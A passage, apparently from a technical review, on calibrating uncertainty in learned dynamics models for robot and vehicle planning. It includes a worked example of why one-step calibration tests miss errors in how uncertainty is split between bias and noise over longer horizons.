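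Recalibration can correct some of these errors. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) resembles LUCCa, which widens predicted regions using measured errors, but it also uses camera images, so the correction can depend on what is in view. It leaves out the robot's position when dividing the data into areas. After each prediction, it rescales the predicted covariance and passes the result to the next planning step.

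Many safety proofs assume a calibrated model. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) does so, and notes that engineers can recalibrate a neural network's one-step-ahead predictions, but a planner needs calibrated predictions much further ahead.

Wang and colleagues warn that good calibration on average does not guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical situations. If 1% of the test data come from emergency swerves, a model could miss all of them, cover 91% of the rest, and still reach 90% coverage overall. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with the uncertainty just before a safety breach, and they call validation over many steps essential.

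A one-step calibration test cannot check how a model divides uncertainty between lack of data and noise, because each outcome shows only the total error. Suppose a car's sideways drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step, and half of that variance comes from an unknown constant bias. A model that estimates the total variance correctly but attributes 90% of it to noise would pass the test. Over 20 steps, however, the true standard deviation is 1.45 metres and the model predicts 0.76, so a margin of two standard deviations would be 1.5 metres when it should be 2.9.

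Checking predictions 20 steps ahead would expose this error if the test data cover enough different values of the bias. A thousand runs of one car that steers straight would instead make the model look too cautious.
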